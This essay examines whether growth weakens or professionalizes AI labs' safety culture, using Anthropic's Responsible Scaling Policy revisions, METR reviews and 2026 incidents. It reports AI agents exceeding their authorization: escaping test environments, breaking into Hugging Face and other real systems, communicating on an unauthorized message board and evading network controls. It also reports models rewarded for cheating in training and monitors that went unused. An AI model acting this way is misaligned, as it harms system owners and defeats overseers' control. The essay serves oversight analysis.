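When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, the company dissolved their team, and nobody with the same standing remained to push for the computing power promised to the team. A formal rule can stay in force after the people who wanted it leave. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer filled no matter who resigns, and new employees can read the policy in their first week.

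A rule also binds people who don't share the worry behind it. In explaining the February revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would act as an internal "forcing function" and make the importance of safeguards clear to a "large and growing organization". The company was judging its own rule, but it did build increasingly accurate classifiers (automatic filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons) to meet the policy's requirements.

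Outsiders can check a formal safety process in ways that they can't check a shared norm. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not find that the risk was high, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outsiders could not have reviewed a lab of fifty friends this way, because the friends' reasons for feeling safe would have been mostly unwritten.

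METR reviewed the next report too, with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove private information from the review, though METR could disclose the removals. McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the cuts were extensive and would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify.

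### Box-ticking, loosened rules and unforeseen dangers

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on what happens when a procedure spreads faster than the habits it depends on. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals after they introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists, and they reported almost complete compliance. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that the death rate across 101 hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance.

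The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. But most of the gap more likely arose because its hospitals had volunteered and taught their teams to use the checklist, while Ontario could see only whether someone had ticked it. SabreTech's mechanics similarly signed off on safety caps they hadn't fitted.

Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of compliance about once a year, but that review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that a test took place but not that the test was any good. METR's reviews are more useful because they examine the quality of the tests, but they require much more access and expertise. Even a conscientious process can miss problems for a long time. Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed for eleven months, according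 to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog post. The company had accidentally defeated the purpose of one of its rules, and it disclosed this because another rule required it to report such lapses.

The people who have to follow a safety framework usually also write it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late under a rule requiring them every three months, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the tight schedule had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security safeguards into force, it amended a footnote so that those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

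Not every change has loosened the rules. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. But by July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, its eighth revision and the fifth that year, so an employee who learned the rules in January would have had to learn them again.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to AINews, it promised to keep its own protections above the industry norm, but that is a weak limit if other companies are relaxing theirs too.

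Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company had no test for flattery. Its 2025 framework separates dangers with established safeguards, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, from less understood ones, such as models that copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was still developing ways to assess the less understood dangers. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August 2026 report, which Mowshowitz called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That same month, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

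### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest measures are now recommendations to the industry.

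Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The company also said that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models exist before the results arrive.

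Government action had been slow, and some safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it chose not to define its future safeguards so loosely that they would be easy to meet, because that would undermine the policy's spirit. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than quietly weakening it. But competition from rivals and the limits of security were already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge as a much smaller company with far less revenue to lose.

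Mowshowitz objected that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on how the new version works, he wrote that the policy's basic design principle is flexibility. He still expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay to match their safety measures. The first condition will seldom be met, because Amodei himself says the companies are rarely more than a few months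 apart. The second requires good information about every rival, including any that publishes little. Neither promise would apply if even one competitor had such a model and had not contained the risk.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic finished one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons classifiers and comparing it with the efforts of outside bug hunters. This work is useful, but a lab can meet every goal on such a list and still release a model it should have held back.

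The new arrangement was soon tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and had said the day before that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold. Under the previous version of the policy, crossing a similar threshold would have obliged Anthropic to install much stronger safeguards.

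On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the delay did not alarm investors, though a single day's trading has many causes.

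Amodei presented this as voluntary. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders still held to the norm of caution after the rule was gone. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under a different chief executive, or if Amodei changed his mind. An employee who thought in January that six weeks had not been enough would have no pledge to cite.

### Do rules replace norms or support them?

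A formal rule can weaken the norm it was meant to enforce. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but the fine made them feel they were paying for the time. Something similar could happen at a lab that sets three days aside for testing. A product manager who used to wait until the tester was satisfied may come to see a fourth day as a favor to the tester.

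By contrast, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found that more detailed contracts went with more trust and cooperation between the two sides. Their paper, *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), is based on a survey of managers who bought computing services from other companies. The managers may have written more detailed contracts with suppliers they already trusted, but the finding doesn't fit well with the idea that formality always drives out goodwill.

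In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), the management scholars Paul Adler and Bryan Borys tried to explain why earlier studies had found that formal rules alienated some employees but helped others by making their jobs clearer. They argued that the type of rule mattered as well as the amount. Coercive procedures try to force effort and obedience out of reluctant staff. Enabling procedures help people who already want to do a job well, by recording what earlier colleagues learned.

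"Two Types of Bureaucracy: Enabling and Coercive" (Adler and Borys, 1996) compares procedures to machines, which designers can make either foolproof or easy to use, and describes four ways in which enabling procedures differ from coercive ones. Staff can fix an enabling procedure when it breaks down (repair), see the reasons for each step (internal transparency), understand how their task fits into the whole (global transparency), and depart from the procedure when they judge that they should (flexibility). Boeing's long and confusing instructions on removal records would do badly on most of these.

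Anthropic's framework is fairly transparent. It explains its reasons at length, and Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular security clearance, so an engineer can see how her test contributed to the company's view of the danger. Flexibility is harder to judge. Adler and Borys meant the freedom of the people doing the work, such as a tester who spends an extra day on an odd result, but Mowshowitz noticed flexibility that belongs mainly to the executives who decide on releases. Safety rules have to help testers find problems and also constrain executives who would rather not hear about them, so a lab may need enabling procedures for its testers and fairly coercive ones for its leaders.

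Formal commitments also affect who joins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a published rule helps attract people who hold the norm behind it. Removing the rule could then change who applies before it changes any decision about a model.

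## Does growth weaken or strengthen safety? Both arguments tested on 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several labs were testing entered computer systems without permission. The labs published fairly frank accounts of what had gone wrong and stopped some of their work. That summer, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter about slowing AI development. This section uses these events to test the claims that growth dilutes a lab's safety culture and that growth professionalizes it. Each claim depends on four premises, some with much better support than others.

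### The dilution argument

The dilution argument is that a lab's early staff held strong safety norms, people hired later hold weaker ones, and a lab growing this fast can't teach newcomers enough to close the gap. On this view, weaker norms lead to worse decisions.

OpenAI's history casts doubt on the strength of early norms. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries a Reuters investigation from late 2026, reports that some staff raised concerns about lax security before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees. Some who went to leaders or the board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Even if the early staff who complained did hold the norm, as a defender of the dilution argument can reply, newcomers can't dilute a norm that managers weren't already following.

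It is also unclear whether people who joined later care less about safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, joined after ChatGPT's release and resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company's culture was broken. However, one conspicuous resignation is weak evidence about thousands of other recruits, many of whom applied after the labs had become famous and rich.

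Teaching could close part of the gap. In Harrison and Carroll's simulation, cultures settled at a steady level even during rapid growth, and in the worked example a lab that tripled every year kept about three-quarters of its founders' commitment. But this only works if leaders and managers keep passing the norm on, and experienced colleagues are scarce. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

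Weaker norms can cause worse decisions even if a few senior people make the big ones, because many safety decisions are small and the people who make them often don't know that they are making one. At Boeing, for example, no executive decided to leave out the missing bolts. The average commitment of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may therefore still matter, even though the people who make its big decisions include all the founders.

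### The professionalization argument

According to the professionalization argument, informal norms are unreliable, and growth gives a lab the money and specialists to replace them with procedures. On this view, the procedures govern important decisions and improve them, whether or not the people following them share the founders' worries.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic held back an early Claude in 2022, both with little formal procedure, which is evidence against the first premise. But neither company had much revenue to lose at the time, and the Reuters account suggests that informal concern did little for OpenAI's security in those years.

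Growth brings resources. The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to other work in 2026 outnumbered its entire staff at the start of 2023. But growth also creates problems that absorb those resources. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that many of its safety goals require coordination across many departments, which a lab of 85 people could manage informally. The best reply is that some dangers come from the model rather than the size of the company. If a lab of 85 people had a model that hackers wanted to steal, it would face the same hackers with far fewer defenders.

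Procedures often don't extend to people outside the organization. The classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August left its contractors' chats unchecked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ValuJet's training similarly never reached the agency workers who handled its planes. The counterargument is that Anthropic's rules also required it to disclose the gap.

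The premise that procedures improve decisions is hard to check from outside, because the labs have controlled what outsiders can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to trust that a harsher review would also have appeared.

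That changed in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff and let them publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

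### What each argument predicts

| | If growth dilutes safety norms | If growth professionalizes safety |
|---|---|---|
| Where failures happen | Where staff are newest | Where formal checks don't reach |
| Who notices first | Outsiders, or veterans whom colleagues ignore | The lab's own monitors and reviewers |
| When the lab slows down | When outsiders force it to | When a test result or a rule requires it |
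| Newcomers' concern about AI risk | Weak | Less important, because rules bind them anyway |

Commercial pressure could produce many of the same failures without any change in staff.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several organizational causes. The company had not extended the safeguards it used on its public products to all its internal tests. It had monitors that read the models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

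People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

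Outside specialists were harsher. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argued that the security team knew which internal service the agents were exploiting and still failed to add monitoring, which he called "nothing short of negligence". Reuters also reported that employees often modified OpenAI's internal tools, including the environments where researchers test models, but that the company had not regularly reviewed the tools' security. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

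On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of that environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Anthropic didn't discover the earliest incident, which happened in April, for about three months. According to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Meta also said that summer that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

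Speed contributed too. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but people had to judge each flag and sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. Some faulty environments rewarded models for cheating, and Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the July incidents. The pressure is unlikely to ease soon. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

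These accounts fit the professionalization argument's prediction about where failures happen. OpenAI's monitoring worked on many of its training runs but did not cover the tests that went wrong, and Anthropic's work on its own security missed tests that other companies ran. More hiring could also ease Anthropic's shortage of reliable reviewers, if the lab hired for that job. But the argument poorly predicts who notices failures first. OpenAI's monitoring tool and one of its teams detected the problem, yet the company let the tests continue. Anthropic looked for problems only after a rival was embarrassed.

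The dilution argument is harder to test because neither company included in its account how long the people involved had worked there. The NTSB published the door workers' experience after the Boeing accident, and the same information about a dozen people at OpenAI would be more useful here than the company's total headcount. Neither company listed inexperienced staff among the causes, but they might not have checked, or might not want to blame recruits in public.

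Robinson instead blamed OpenAI's method of releasing products, finding problems and then improving its safeguards, which he thought guaranteed periodic failures that would grow as the models became more capable. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) also describes him as complaining about a fast-paced culture. If he is right, new hires who fully absorbed OpenAI's culture would still make the same mistakes as the people who taught them.

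### Pauses, a shelved model and reassigned engineers

A lab might slow down because its staff still hold the founders' norms, because a written process requires it, or because outsiders are watching. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

| 2026 | Lab | Action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of a model's training | Signs that the model was learning to cheat |
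| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to training environments for about a month | Its own checks were falling behind |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its security team's judgment that risks were growing faster than defences |
| July and August | Anthropic | Paused outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, higher-risk training | OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's own three incidents |
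| August | OpenAI | Paused some training and moved engineers to security | The Hugging Face breach |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | An agent in training got around network controls |
| September | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Disappointing results on whether it stayed within its authority |

Anthropic's spring measures are the best evidence of internal caution because they came before the July disclosures. The company reassigned 150 engineers, and most teams had finished the temporary work by early summer, although people sometimes describe the move as a response to the summer's incidents. If the company grew steadily, these engineers were nearly one in twenty of its staff in April. Its product teams stopped developing most new features during the reassignment. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old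 job, which suggests formal process as well as concern.

However, these measures created less conflict between safety and revenue than delaying a release would. Anthropic needs good security to keep its models from being stolen, and a model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product. The public also knows about the measures mainly from Anthropic's own account, which it published when it needed to show that it had been careful. The measures didn't prevent the failures they came closest to addressing. The earliest unauthorized access happened in an outside environment that the security drive didn't cover, in April, the same month the drive began. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

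The pauses in July and August look more like responses to outside pressure. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach four days after Hugging Face made it public. By late August, OpenAI also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs' pauses were partly a response to the employees' letter, but that both companies were still working on more powerful models. One person told Reuters that in August a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

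On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got around the network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety post. In June, OpenAI's staff had received an alert about agents misusing its internal systems but let the test continue. Its staff can't have changed much in three months, so hiring is a poor explanation for the different responses.

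New rules are a better one, along with the scrutiny that followed the breach. After July, OpenAI clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired engineer who had to justify stopping in June would now have to justify continuing. A lab can write that default into a rule quickly, but it may take years to become a habit among staff.

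OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November, a costly delay if its models lose value as quickly as Anthropic's. OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, since customers want an agent that stays within its instructions. But a lab that cared only about its launch date could have released the model and fixed it later, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

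*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the new release, presents the pause and the shelved model as part of a process. Models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases. It is too early to know whether managers will still follow the process when the investigations are over and a rival has just released a better model.

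Later reports support both arguments. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios article of 24 November, based on accounts from more than two dozen people, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models as harder to control than earlier ones. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had decided to do so. Six days after the Axios article, Amodei announced the training delay that no incident had prompted.

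### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The Decoder stresses that they asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, and that they disagree about much else.

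*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a first-day copy of the public list of 1,134 signers. The table compares that list with estimates of each lab's staff at the time. Anthropic's estimate assumes steady growth up to its September headcount. OpenAI's range runs from its March headcount to its projected July headcount if it was on track for its target of 8,000.

| Lab | Signers | Estimated staff in July 2026 | Share who signed |
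|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About 4,450 | 12% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 to 5,900 | 6% to 7% |
| Google | 191 | 6,000 at Google DeepMind | About 3% |
| Meta | 62 | No reliable count | Unknown |

Google's share is probably too high, because some of its signers work outside DeepMind. Across the three labs with estimates, about one employee in fifteen signed. By September, the total had passed 1,300.

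Anthropic had grown much faster than OpenAI over the previous year, and its staff were roughly twice as likely to sign the letter. This counts against a simple version of the dilution argument, in which the lab with the most newcomers shows the least concern. But Anthropic screens applicants for their views on safety, and its chief executive and several other founders signed. Employees there may also have heard about the letter sooner.

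Signing the letter was also easier than joining the Google employees' protest against Project Maven, which challenged a contract their company wanted. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter, according to the statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Agreeing with her chief scientist that governments should build a way to slow AI development doesn't show that an employee would delay her own team's launch. Even so, 267 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous, so some evidently thought that signing could harm them.

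Many signers gave no job title or called themselves "member of technical staff", which covers both researchers and engineers. At least nine people at Anthropic and OpenAI gave titles in sales or go-to-market work, and others were recruiters or worked in operations. Concern about the pace of AI has therefore spread beyond researchers, but we can't tell how far because the list doesn't show how many salespeople declined to sign. Commenters tended to blame competition between companies. One Anthropic employee wrote that the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

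The list doesn't include hiring dates, but Anthropic's headcount lets us estimate the minimum number of signers who joined after late 2023, when it had about 300 employees. Even if all 300 had stayed and signed, at least 233 of its 533 signers, or 44%, must have joined later. With ordinary attrition, only about 220 of the 300 would have remained, raising the minimum to about 313 signers, or 59%. Several hundred people who joined after Anthropic wrote its first safety framework were therefore worried enough about the pace of AI to sign.

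The same total is still compatible with heavy dilution. All 220 remaining early employees may have signed while only about 7% of later hires did, or both groups may have signed at the same rate of 12%. Listing the hiring year beside each signature, including the anonymous ones, would show which is closer to the truth.
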